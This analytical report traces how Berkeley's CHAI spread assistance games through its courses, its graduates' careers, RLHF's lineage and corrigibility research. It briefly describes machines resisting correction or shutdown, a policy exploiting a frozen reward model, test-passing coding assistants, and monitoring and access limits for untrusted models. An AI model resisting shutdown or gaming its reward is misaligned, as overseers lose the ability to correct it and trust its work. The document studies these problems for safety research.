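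The 2020 progress report overstates the case when it says this "ensures" that current and future students will understand the importance of the risks. As evidence of the book's reach, the report cites a 2016 survey that found it to be the most widely adopted of roughly 80,000 computer science textbooks. But the survey can only have counted editions from before the CIRL paper, and lecturers may keep using an old edition for years. The adoption figures therefore give only an upper limit on how many courses teach assistance games.

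At 1,133 pages, the book is also far too long for one course. A class would have to read about 80 pages a week to finish it in a 14-week term. Lecturers choose chapters, and many will choose the ones their later courses depend on. Assistance games are easy to drop because students need probability, sequential decisions and some game theory to follow them. The general warning about badly chosen objectives takes only a few minutes to explain, so it has probably reached many more classrooms than the theory. A syllabus or exam question on assistance games from someone outside CHAI would be much better evidence than book sales that the theory is being taught.

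The courses that CHAI's 2020 report lists don't supply that evidence. All three were graduate courses at Berkeley, and Russell taught or co-taught each of them:

- "Human-Compatible AI," with Dragan, in spring 2016
- "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence," with Critch, in fall 2018
- "Foundations for Beneficial AI," with two philosophers and an economist, in spring 2020

The courses did recruit people. Fisac's interest in the subject began with the 2016 course, and the report also credits the courses with attracting Smitha Milli, who became the first author of a 2017 paper on whether robots should be obedient. But a specialist course taught by the idea's inventor is almost the opposite of one that would pass the teaching test. The 2020 course came closest to reaching a wider audience because it brought in teachers from other departments, though one of the philosophers, Lara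 Buchak, was already a CHAI affiliate.

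## What the doctoral graduates carried with them

CHAI's courses reached only Berkeley students. Its doctoral students had a better chance of spreading assistance games, because they spent years around the idea and then took jobs elsewhere. Many now hold influential posts in universities, AI companies and nonprofits. But of the 13 graduates in the table below, only two have clearly worked on assistance games since 2024, and both are professors.

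### Where they went

The table covers the best-known and the most recent graduates. It draws on CHAI's staff page and progress reports, the graduates' own pages, and a list of this year's graduates from BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI research laboratory that houses CHAI. Some posts may have changed, since CHAI updates its staff page irregularly. The page still lists Hadfield-Menell as an assistant professor and both 2026 graduates as students.

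| Graduate | Finished | Doctoral subject | First post | Latest known post | Assistance-game work since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2019 | Robots that interact safely with people | Waymo | Professor, Princeton | Yes |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2020 | Aligning an AI agent with the person it serves | Facebook | Associate professor, MIT | Yes |
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | Inferring preferences from the state of the world | DeepMind | Google DeepMind | None known |
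| Vael Gates | 2021 | Models of how people understand each other | Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI | None known |
| Smitha Milli | 2022 | Learning objectives from people | Postdoc | Meta | None known |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2022 | Robustness and testing of AI models | Center for AI Safety | Director, Center for AI Safety | None known |
| Andrea Bajcsy | 2022 or 2023 | Robots that learn from people | Carnegie Mellon | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | None known |
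| Adam Gleave | 2023 | Reward functions and robustness | FAR AI | Founder, FAR AI | None known |
| Michael Dennis | 2023 | Automatic design of training environments | DeepMind | Google DeepMind | None known |
| Sam Toyer | 2024 | Learning by imitation | OpenAI | OpenAI | None known |
| Olivia Watkins | 2024 | Learning with human supervision | OpenAI | OpenAI | None known |
| Niklas Lauffer | 2026 | Safety when several agents interact | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | None known |
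| Hanlin Zhu | 2026 | Reasoning in language models | OpenAI | OpenAI | None known |

Seven of the 13 published on assistance games as students, if inverse reward design counts: Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Shah, Gates, Milli, Gleave and Dennis. Most of them seem to have since stopped working on the idea. Milli, for example, helped write "Inverse Reward Design" and has since measured how Twitter's ranking algorithm affects its users. That research still concerns machines with badly chosen objectives, but not machines that are unsure of their objectives. Lawrence Chan is a similar case, though CHAI's page is unclear about whether he has finished his doctorate. He was first author of a 2019 assistance-game paper about people who are still learning what they like, and he now evaluates language models at METR, a nonprofit.

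The four who finished in 2024 or later differ in that none of them made assistance games a main subject. All four went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but this is weak evidence about CHAI because the choice was normal for Berkeley students. Only five of the 37 graduates on BAIR's 2026 list name a university post as their next step.

"None known" is also weaker evidence for people at companies than for professors, because companies keep some of their research private. But if many graduates had kept working on the theory, it would probably be better known by now. In 2025 *AssistanceZero*, whose first author was a CHAI student, still called assistance games "a poorly studied method for training AI assistants."

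### Two professors

When MIT hired Hadfield-Menell, CHAI believed it was the first time a major university had hired someone whose job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI and on Russell's "new model." Russell qualified this claim with "as far as we know" in the 2020 report, and nobody seems to have checked it. But a job at MIT is a much stronger sign of acceptance than a conference paper, because a department that hires a professor expects decades of work.

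Descriptions of Hadfield-Menell's research have changed a good deal. When CHAI announced his new job, it said he had tried to develop frameworks that "account for uncertainty about the objective being optimized." On his current page, Hadfield-Menell says his group studies the internal workings of AI systems, "learning robustly from human feedback," and the social structures needed to oversee AI. He still wants AI systems to act on the goals of their users and of society, but he doesn't mention uncertainty about those goals.

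His group's publications show the same change. The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025, and only "Open-Universe Assistance Games" (2025) has the framework in its title. The four people who wrote it also wrote a 2024 paper on the closely related problem of inferring goals from open-ended conversation. One of them, Andreea Bobu, was first author on CHAI's prize-winning paper "LESS is More," so two of the four had already worked on these questions at Berkeley.

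Much of the rest of the list comes from one student, Stephen Casper, who is an author of 20 of the 31 papers. ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* describes Casper's emphasis as interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), robustness and auditing. Casper had worked with CHAI before starting at MIT and co-wrote a 2021 paper with Russell and others on how neural networks divide into clusters. CHAI's influence therefore reached a second generation of students, but in this case they mostly took up the center's other research.

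Hadfield-Menell also moved from studying one person and one machine to studying larger groups. His thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, already borrowed its main term from economics, where a principal relies on an agent who may have different interests or information. Since then, his group has studied formal contracts between AI agents, copyright law and outside audits of AI companies. An assistance game can't settle most of these questions because it assumes that the machine shares the person's reward, while a company and the public often want different things from the same system.

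Fernández Fisac kept far more of the original theory. As a student, he was first author, with Gates, Hadfield-Menell and others, of a paper on robots that expect people to teach them. In July 2026, he and Lazarski took up the same problem and tried to make it easy enough for a robot to solve while it works.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot reasons in four steps. It first imagines a person who works as if she were alone, then a simple robot that takes her behavior at face value. Next it imagines a person who knows she is dealing with that simple robot and chooses actions that will lead it to the right goal. Finally, the real robot interprets what it sees as the behavior of this more strategic person. The chain could continue, with the person anticipating the smarter robot, but they prove that further steps add nothing in the class of games they study.

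This matters most when the robot starts with a wrong guess. In the block-building example, the person couldn't correct a robot that took her behavior at face value and was only 25 percent confident in the right shape. The same is true for any starting confidence *b* below one third, because her most informative move raises it to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is still below one half. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term. Fisac has therefore kept both the safety argument and the mathematics, and has passed them to a student.

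Hadfield-Menell and Fisac had similar starting points, and both were free to choose their subjects. Robotics may explain part of the difference between them. A robot that helps someone build things has an obvious partner, a short list of possible goals and a steady stream of actions to learn from. All of these are harder to define for a language model.

### From Berkeley to Google DeepMind

Shah came to Berkeley to study programming languages, but switched to AI safety in his fourth year and joined CHAI in fall 2017. In his thesis, he studied what a machine can learn from the way people have already arranged the world, before it sees anyone act. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care to walk around it. A robot can conclude that it should do the same, without being given a rule about vases.

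That method is closer to inverse reinforcement learning than to an assistance game, since the people who arranged the room weren't trying to teach the robot anything. But Shah also knew the full theory well. He was first author of "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning," which *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* credits with showing that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

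Five years later, Shah was first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. The paper proposes two lines of defense against an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge its behavior. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring the model and restricting its access, much as a security team would treat an employee it didn't trust.

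Neither line of defense is an assistance game. The nearest thing in the plan's overview is uncertainty estimation, which Shah and colleagues list among techniques that can strengthen the other measures. Uncertainty about the reward plays a much larger role in an assistance game because it gives the machine a reason to accept correction, whereas the second line of defense is meant for a machine that may have no such reason.

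Shah and colleagues also explain why they prefer measures "that can easily be applied to the current ML pipeline." They think it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and some approaches that could offer stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. They don't name assistance games there, but CHAI's search for provably beneficial systems fits their description of the approaches they set aside. A researcher who accepts this reasoning could believe the theory is right and still work on something else.

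The plan has 30 authors, so it is a poor guide to what Shah thinks of assistance games. At least four of them have ties to CHAI: Shah, Anca Dragan, the former research fellow Alex Turner, and Scott Emmons, whose doctoral adviser was Russell. People from CHAI helped set the safety strategy of a leading AI company. That is an important result for a center that wanted to train safety researchers, even though the strategy doesn't rest on the center's best-known idea.

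Shah may have spread other people's ideas more widely than his own. While at CHAI, he started the Alignment Newsletter, which by September 2020 had summarized almost 1,500 papers for more than 1,700 subscribers, in English and Mandarin. Students could get an overview of AI safety from it without taking a Berkeley course or choosing one theory.

### A nonprofit founder

Gleave had done less work on the theory to begin with. His one clear contribution to it was a 2018 workshop paper with Shah, Hadfield-Menell and Sören Mindermann on a more active form of inverse reward design. Most of his doctoral work was about how to tell whether a reward function is right and how to find hidden weaknesses in trained systems.

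On the first problem, Gleave developed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Shane Legg of DeepMind was a co-author, so this work had links to a company well before Gleave graduated. Gleave also led a group at CHAI that published a free software library of methods for learning from demonstrations. Both projects help people infer a reward and check the result, whether or not they model the human as a player.

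On the second problem, he showed that an opponent could make a well-trained game-playing system fail by behaving in a seemingly random way. He later worked with Russell and others on an attack that applied the same idea to Go programs, which were much stronger targets. That work appeared around the time he finished his doctorate and left to run FAR AI, which Russell described in 2023 as a new research company focused on AI safety.

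Gleave left CHAI with a suspicion of systems that merely seem to work, and with a network of colleagues. Gates, who helped with Fisac's early paper on teaching, now runs FAR AI's community work. Both CHAI graduates had some experience with assistance games, but neither needs the theory for their current job.

Gleave's career is weak evidence that assistance games failed, because he mostly chose other problems from the start, which CHAI allowed. Someone who dropped the theory after years of work on it would be stronger evidence, since they may have learned something about its limits. If CHAI had accepted only students who wanted to work on assistance games, it would probably have spread the idea further, but it might not have produced the Go result or FAR AI.

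### Dragan in two places

Dragan co-wrote the CIRL paper, helped start CHAI and advised both Hadfield-Menell and Shah. By April 2025 she was also at Google DeepMind. Shah and colleagues listed her as last author, a position that often goes to a senior leader. CHAI still lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley and the head of the InterACT Lab, which received a gift from Open Philanthropy in February 2025, so she seems to have worked at Berkeley and Google DeepMind at the same time.

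A professor in this position connects the academic and laboratory routes more closely than a graduate can. A new graduate usually joins a company as one researcher among many, while a senior professor may help decide what a whole team works on. She can hire people she trained and bring the company's problems back to her students at Berkeley. If Google DeepMind adopted an idea from the InterACT Lab, the university and the company could both reasonably claim credit.

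Shah had accepted a job at Google DeepMind by September 2020, well before Dragan moved there. The academic and laboratory routes had overlapped from the beginning. Pieter Abbeel, another CHAI professor and author of the CIRL paper, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, as the center was getting started.

The dates don't suggest that the company prompted Dragan's recent interest in empowerment, the alternative that gives an assistant no reward to infer. Dragan and Abbeel had already helped write "AvE: Assistance via Empowerment," which appeared at NeurIPS in 2020. At least one inventor of the assistance game was therefore looking for alternatives while still at Berkeley.

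### How students learned at CHAI

CHAI's formal training consisted of advising, two weekly seminars, graduate courses and practice mentoring interns. But in the 2020 report, Russell wrote that graduate students valued the informal side even more. They learned from each other, had productive disagreements and felt free to choose research for moral reasons. That kind of training can change how someone picks problems throughout their career, but it doesn't push everyone toward the same theory.

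The center's current mentors also have varied interests. Of the ten mentors CHAI lists for prospective interns, only Mark Bedaywi studies machines that start out uncertain of a user's preferences. Ben Plaut works on a related idea, training agents to ask for help when they meet something unfamiliar. Others study health care, interpretability, news recommendations and faster ways to calculate probabilities. An intern who joins CHAI today will probably learn about something other than assistance games.

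The subject still attracts some new people. Bedaywi began his doctorate in 2024 and is an author of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. His co-adviser, Nika Haghtalab, who specializes in machine learning theory, is also an author. She became a CHAI affiliate in 2020 or 2021, after an early career at other universities, and came to the idea through CHAI as an established researcher. A table of departing graduates leaves out people who arrive this way.

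### Did CHAI change people or attract them?

CHAI has some evidence that it drew people into the field. Besides the growing number of applicants who named the center, Russell reported in 2020 that a record six new doctoral students had joined to work with him and Dragan. The annual workshop also grew quickly:

| Year | Participants |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 |
| 2018 | 50 |
| 2019 | 90 |
| 2020 (online) | 150 |
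| 2021 (online) | More than 150 |

The 2021 participants came from more than 100 institutions, according to Russell, so the meeting drew people from beyond Berkeley. But moving online probably accounts for some of the growth, since nobody had to pay for a flight.

All of these figures come from CHAI, which was reporting to its donors and the public. CHAI gave no number for its claim about applicants, and interest in AI was rising at most universities. Growth also wasn't steady after the record of six students. Russell reported only two new graduate students for the year to April 2023, although CHAI's staff page lists at least four who started in fall 2022. A discrepancy that large in such a small group suggests that CHAI wasn't counting consistently.

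CHAI claims that a little over half of the 2020 workshop participants made significant changes to their work because of the event. If all 150 answered, that would be about 75 people, but CHAI doesn't give the number of replies, and people who enjoyed the workshop were probably more likely to answer. CHAI also doesn't explain what counted as significant, so a participant might have changed research fields or just added a paragraph to a grant proposal. It would have been more useful to ask the same people a year later what they had published.

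Selection is a bigger problem, because several people in CHAI's profiles cared about AI safety before they arrived. Shah joined after he became convinced that it was important. Daniel Filan had already worked on whether an advanced AI would change its own goals. Rachel Freedman had helped run a student society on existential risk at Oxford. People like these might well have gone into AI safety anyway, at another university or at a company, though CHAI probably made them better at it and gave them useful contacts.

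Berkeley seems to have made more difference for others. Fisac was a robotics student when he took Russell's 2016 course. Hadfield-Menell turned toward AI safety after he came to Berkeley, but he had done so by the time of the CIRL paper, before the center opened. His advisers therefore deserve more credit than the grant.

Dorsa Sadigh's success is the hardest to credit to CHAI. She is a professor at Stanford and comes first in CHAI's 2020 list of successful alumni. But she began her doctorate in 2012 in Shankar Sastry's laboratory, came to CHAI through a joint project with Dragan, and finished in 2017, less than a year and a half after the center opened. The list covers anyone with significant training from CHAI or its professors, so it can include people whom the grants barely helped.

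CHAI says that 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016 were on topics directly related to its goals. One of its examples is a study of how to reduce traffic jams on roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars. By that standard, much of robotics would count as directly related to CHAI's goals. Sadigh's student Erdem Bıyık went the other way, from Stanford to CHAI. After finishing at Stanford in 2022, he spent a year at CHAI as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, then became a professor at the University of Southern California.

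Many students also had outside funding. Alyssa Li Dayan won a fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, Cassidy Laidlaw has one from the US Defense Department, and Karim Abdel Sadek has one for research on cooperative AI. These awards probably freed CHAI's money for other students, but they also mean that some of the center's best students could have afforded to study almost anywhere. Open Philanthropy supported Milli twice, first through CHAI and then, after Berkeley, with a grant for early-career researchers that paid for their postdoc.

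## Whether laboratories and independent groups spread the same ideas

Most of CHAI's recent graduates joined companies that already trained their models on human preferences. The companies' usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the closest thing to an assistance game in wide use, because the machine learns its reward from people instead of using a formula that someone wrote down. This similarity makes RLHF the hardest case to judge. CHAI's idea has reached a huge number of people if RLHF descends from the assistance game, but the laboratories may instead have spread a separate idea that looks similar.

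### How RLHF works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked out the modern version on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one in which the machine was doing better, taking three to five seconds per choice. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to describe in a reward function.

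A model has to turn these choices into scores. It relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and only the gap between them matters. With equal scores, people choose each option half the time. With a gap of one point, they choose the higher-scoring option 73 percent of the time, and with a gap of two points, 88 percent. Chess ratings work similarly. Training adjusts a neural network, called the reward model, until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the best fit puts A about one point ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the machine to earn high scores from the reward model.

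Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, and the researchers fitted a reward model to all of them.
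3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it toward answers that the reward model scored highly.

In the third step, the model also paid a penalty for drifting away from how it had behaved after the first. For each answer, it tried to maximize

r(answer) − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer after step 1)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange answers that fool the reward model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduce an Atari experiment that shows the danger. Researchers froze a reward model and trained a new player against it. The player's predicted score kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

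The third step can also turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Suppose a prompt has two sensible answers, equally likely after step 1, and 73 percent of contractors prefer the first. The best policy under the formula multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1, the model gives the majority's answer 73 percent of the time. If β is 0.2, it gives that answer more than 99 percent of the time. In practice, InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

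### What the usual version leaves out

In an assistance game, the machine stays uncertain about the reward while it acts, the human is a player, and the machine updates its estimate of what the human wants based on her actions. RLHF has the last feature during training but mostly lacks the other two.

The 2017 version came closer to the first mark than its successors did. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, so the machine's uncertainty guided its questions. But the policy maximized the average of the models' scores and never acted in order to learn. The researchers called their way of choosing questions a crude approximation, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

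InstructGPT had a single reward model, and most of its comparisons involved answers from before reinforcement learning began. Reward model training and reinforcement learning can be repeated with fresh comparisons, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this online form of RLHF from the offline form, which uses a fixed set of preferences. Online RLHF corrects the reward during training, but after a company releases the model, users can't change the reward it was trained on, at least until the company trains the next version.

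The human in RLHF supplies labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, her rule for choosing doesn't depend on what the machine believes, and Christiano and colleagues added only a 10 percent chance that she answers at random. She usually isn't the user, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had to guess what a customer meant from the prompt alone and could guess wrong.

For example, suppose a woman asks an assistant to fix her cover letter, and 60 percent of people who ask this want proofreading while 40 percent want a rewrite. The right kind of help is worth 10 to her, the wrong kind is worth −5, and having to answer a question is worth −1.

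| The assistant | If she wants proofreading | If she wants a rewrite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreads | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Rewrites | −5 | 10 | 1 |
| Asks, then does what she says | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An agent whose reward for each reply is fixed at the average over all users proofreads everyone's letter, while an agent in an assistance game asks the user what she wants, because her answer will change what it does. It doesn't ask if it is already more than 14/15 (about 93 percent) sure, because the question is then not worth her trouble.

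RLHF had trouble finding the third row because Ouyang and colleagues ended each training episode after one answer. A question earned only the reward model's score for the question itself, since its benefit came in the next answer, after the episode had ended. A laboratory could fix this by training on whole conversations and scoring how they turn out. The gap therefore comes from the usual setup rather than from the use of comparisons.

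Contractors who like questions can still teach a model to ask them, but the model learns a habit rather than how to judge when asking is useful. InstructGPT similarly hedged too much, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told their contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. A chatbot's unsure tone is therefore poor evidence that it was trained using an assistance game.

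### Berkeley's case against learning first and acting later

CHAI researchers described this weakness before InstructGPT existed. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues contrast reward learning, which separates learning the reward from acting on it, with assistance, in which one policy does both. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, without knowing whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can only wait or guess, while an assistant makes the dough now, since every pie needs it, and asks about the filling when she is free.

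Because the assistant plans around answers it expects to get later, it can keep its options open and skip questions that wouldn't affect its plan. These behaviors follow from maximizing a reward that the assistant can't see but can learn about, so nobody has to program them in.

The argument is sound within its scope, but the demonstrations used small simulated worlds. Shah and colleagues also treated the person as part of the robot's environment, with a known rule for how she behaves. This made the problem much easier to solve, but it left out how a person adapts to the machine. Their comparison is also least favorable to reward learning that stops before the machine acts. Online RLHF does somewhat better, though its policy still doesn't choose actions in order to learn from them.

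Other Berkeley researchers showed how RLHF fits into the same mathematics. Their paper "Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice," from 2020, treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where better options are exponentially more likely:

P(she chooses c) = e^(k × r(c)) / (sum of e^(k × r) over all her options)

The number k measures how reliably she picks the best option. If she has two options and k is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A demonstration is a choice from everything she could have done, and pressing an off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue. Even the way people have arranged a room, which Shah studied, counts as a choice. A comparison is then one of many kinds of evidence about the reward, and a machine could combine it with the others.

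Russell credited this framework and the one by Shah and colleagues with clearing up many confusions in existing methods of learning rewards. That may be their main value, but both appeared about three years after Christiano and colleagues' paper. They show that the assistance game can describe RLHF after the fact, which is not evidence that RLHF came from it.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends assistance games for analyzing RLHF. In that framework, a researcher asks how well the person and machine do together, rather than how well the reward model predicts labels. One suggested use is to work out when to collect feedback and what to ask first. The paper's first author, Stephen Casper, was Hadfield-Menell's student, so this link between the assistance-game and RLHF literatures also began in CHAI's network.

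### Who learned from whom

Two methods can look alike because they draw on the same earlier work, because one influenced the other, or because one group adopted the other's entire method. The laboratories' own papers name the earlier methods they followed, so readers can distinguish these cases fairly well.

Christiano and colleagues cite CIRL and write that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of it, in which the human can only state preferences. They are noting a resemblance, and a fairly weak one, because CIRL is a broad framework. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already counted apprenticeship learning, in which a robot learns from a person and then acts alone, as a subclass of their games. A method can therefore be an instance of CIRL and still lack most of what makes the theory interesting.

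Christiano and colleagues trace the method itself to three papers published before CIRL. They say they follow the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. Their own contribution was to apply the approach at a larger scale. Akrour's tasks were small or had four degrees of freedom, while the new ones had dozens or used the raw images of Atari games. People also made about a hundred times as many comparisons, but because they judged short clips instead of whole attempts, this took less than ten times as much human time.

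Histories of the field give much the same account. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Before that, people had trained machines by scoring or criticizing their actions directly. The name RLHF came later, and Christiano and colleagues still used the older name.

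Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the ideas behind RLHF much further back, to seventeenth-century writing on decisions, utility theory and the control of machines. They find little mention of inverse reinforcement learning in the RLHF literature, although the two problems are closely related. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method, and they want researchers to compare the two fields more. If RLHF researchers seldom discussed even inverse reinforcement learning, the broader subject CIRL comes from, then CIRL is unlikely to have been their main influence.

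The researchers working on assistance games also started from a somewhat different plan. *Post-morteming my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by an author of the 2019 assistance-game paper on people who are still learning what they like, describes a naive version of it, which was to collect a huge record of human behavior, infer from it a reward that represents human values, and train an AI to maximize that reward. CIRL was partly a response to the problems with this plan. RLHF avoided some of them by having people judge behavior instead of watching how they behave.

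Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, provide the best evidence of influence. They propose learning a reward model from a user's feedback, then using trained assistants to help people judge harder tasks. They discuss CIRL at some length and object that it replaces the problem of writing a reward function with the problem of writing a prior over reward functions. They also object that it assumes the user can see her own reward, in which case she could tell the machine what it is.

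Leike and colleagues credit CIRL with two insights that "also motivate our research direction." One is that a machine can be easier to align if it optimizes a reward it can't see directly. The other is that finding efficient ways for people to communicate their intentions is central to the problem. They also suggest that a machine should defer to a person when its reward model is very uncertain, though they cite research on recognizing unfamiliar inputs for that idea. So the assistance game helped a leading laboratory describe the problem, but they listed it under alternatives to their own approach.

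Even this acknowledgment is missing from the 2022 InstructGPT paper, which has no reference to CIRL or the off-switch game. Ouyang and colleagues say their method follows two OpenAI papers, from 2019 and 2020, on training language models to continue text in a given style and to summarize text. Those papers built on the 2017 work.

Citations don't record conversations, and the researchers had many chances to talk. Abbeel, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Leike co-wrote all three laboratory papers. He wrote carefully about CIRL in 2018 and later helped lead the InstructGPT project. Ouyang and colleagues thank Gillian Hadfield and some 20 others for discussions that helped shape their research. Hadfield is a legal scholar who has co-written work on alignment with Hadfield-Menell.

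Still, every main part of the RLHF recipe has a documented source other than CIRL. Both methods clearly come from the wish to learn rewards instead of writing them, and work on assistance games had some influence on how researchers at DeepMind framed the problem. But there is no sign that a laboratory adopted the assistance game itself, and RLHF would very probably have looked much the same if nobody in Berkeley had written about it.

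### What laboratories train with now

Companies have since added other methods to RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026) divides the training that follows a language model's initial general phase into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions in the right format. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check. Lambert writes that RLHF was the main part of this training in early 2023 but is now "just one piece" of it.

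Verifiable rewards are close to Russell's standard model of AI, in which the objective is fixed and known. A program that passes its tests earns the reward, regardless of what the user intended. A coding assistant can therefore become excellent at passing tests but have no particular reason to check whether they describe what the user wants. In this respect, the field has moved further from the assistance game since InstructGPT.

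Preference tuning has also changed. The RLHF chapter of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It also covers Constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the judging according to written principles. These methods save effort, but neither treats the user as a player in a game or gives the model a probability distribution over what she might want.

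Neither book's chapter plan has a heading for assistance games. No leading laboratory has publicly said that it trains its released models as players in an assistance game or bases its training method on the theory. Lambert warns that companies often hide their newest research, so some may use reward uncertainty in private. A model could also learn from long conversations to behave like a good assistant in Shah and colleagues' sense, without anyone having formally specified the game. The best public evidence would be a test of whether the model asks more questions when the answer matters more, and stops once it knows enough.

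### Corrigibility comes to Berkeley

Independent groups have a clearer success, which began with a problem rather than a method. In 2015, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with two co-authors, presented the paper "Corrigibility" at a workshop of a major AI conference. They asked how to build a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down, even though nearly any goal gives it a reason to resist. The machine should also avoid manipulating the people in charge and ensure that any machines it builds share these traits.

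Soares and colleagues examined the idea of giving the machine a compensating reward, so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. The machine then has no reason to prevent the press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. They found problems with each proposal they considered and left the question open.

Berkeley's off-switch game followed about two years later. In his 2020 report, Russell credited Soares and colleagues with defining the problem and said the Berkeley paper had "taken a bite out of" it. He also thought the paper made the subject easier to discuss technically, because critics could point to a particular assumption and say whether it was valid.

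Berkeley researchers took up MIRI's question of how to make a machine accept correction, but gave a different kind of answer. MIRI wanted a machine that would accept correction even if its designers had got its goals wrong. In the off-switch game, the machine accepts correction because it is designed to treat the person as knowing more than it does about what she wants. This is more natural to express in ordinary game theory, which probably helped with reviewers. But the machine defers only while it is uncertain, which gives up part of what MIRI was asking for, so MIRI researchers had reason to feel that Berkeley had solved a different problem.

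The idea also spread without Berkeley's help. Leike and colleagues cite both papers when they list ways a machine's incentives can go wrong. Ouyang and colleagues cite only MIRI's, as an example of how abstract alignment research used to be, in contrast to their own tests on real customers' prompts. The citation is hardly an endorsement, but it shows that a workshop paper from a small nonprofit could reach OpenAI's researchers directly. They did not mention the academic papers on the same problem, which had appeared in more prominent venues.

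### A proof about cooperation

Andrew Critch's theorem is a clearer example of what a university center can add to independent work. It applies to a one-off game between two programs that can read each other's source code. Each program does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. A careful program might follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other program will cooperate." If both follow it, each needs a proof about the other, and the reasoning seems to go in circles forever.

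Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circularity. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true," then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate." If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can verify this from the programs' code, so it can prove that both cooperate. Both programs then find that proof and cooperate.

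Researchers including Yudkowsky and Christiano published this argument in 2014, but it assumed programs that could search for proofs without limit. Real programs have to stop searching at some point, and may do so before they find the proof they need. Critch showed that the argument still works when each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, as long as that limit is large enough. Both MIRI and CHAI cared about the problem because powerful AI systems built by different countries or companies might one day face a similar one.

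Critch began the formal proof at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI, and it was published in 2019. Unlike corrigibility, the idea did not change in the process. Reviewers wanted a tighter proof but did not require a different problem.

CHAI deserves limited credit for this. Critch did the mathematics and took it with him when he moved, and a good logic journal might well have accepted the same paper from someone at MIRI. CHAI gave him a job in which a slow, careful paper counted as success. The result reached logicians and some AI safety researchers but not mainstream machine learning, so it provides little evidence about whether the academic route can change how people build AI.

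### Comparing the three routes

The table compares these cases and lists what Open Philanthropy paid. The grant figures are yearly averages for whole organizations, so they don't measure the funding for any single idea.

| | Academic | Independent | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nine years from CIRL to a test with an enormous number of possible goals | About two years from MIRI's corrigibility paper to Berkeley's answer, and five from the first cooperation proof to the bounded one in a journal | Under five years from Atari games to InstructGPT |
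| Faithfulness | High in CHAI's own papers, lower when outsiders adapt the idea | The cooperation theorem survived intact, but corrigibility got a different kind of answer | Kept the learned reward but dropped the human player and the uncertainty |
| Large models | Little access | Little needed for the theory | Full access |
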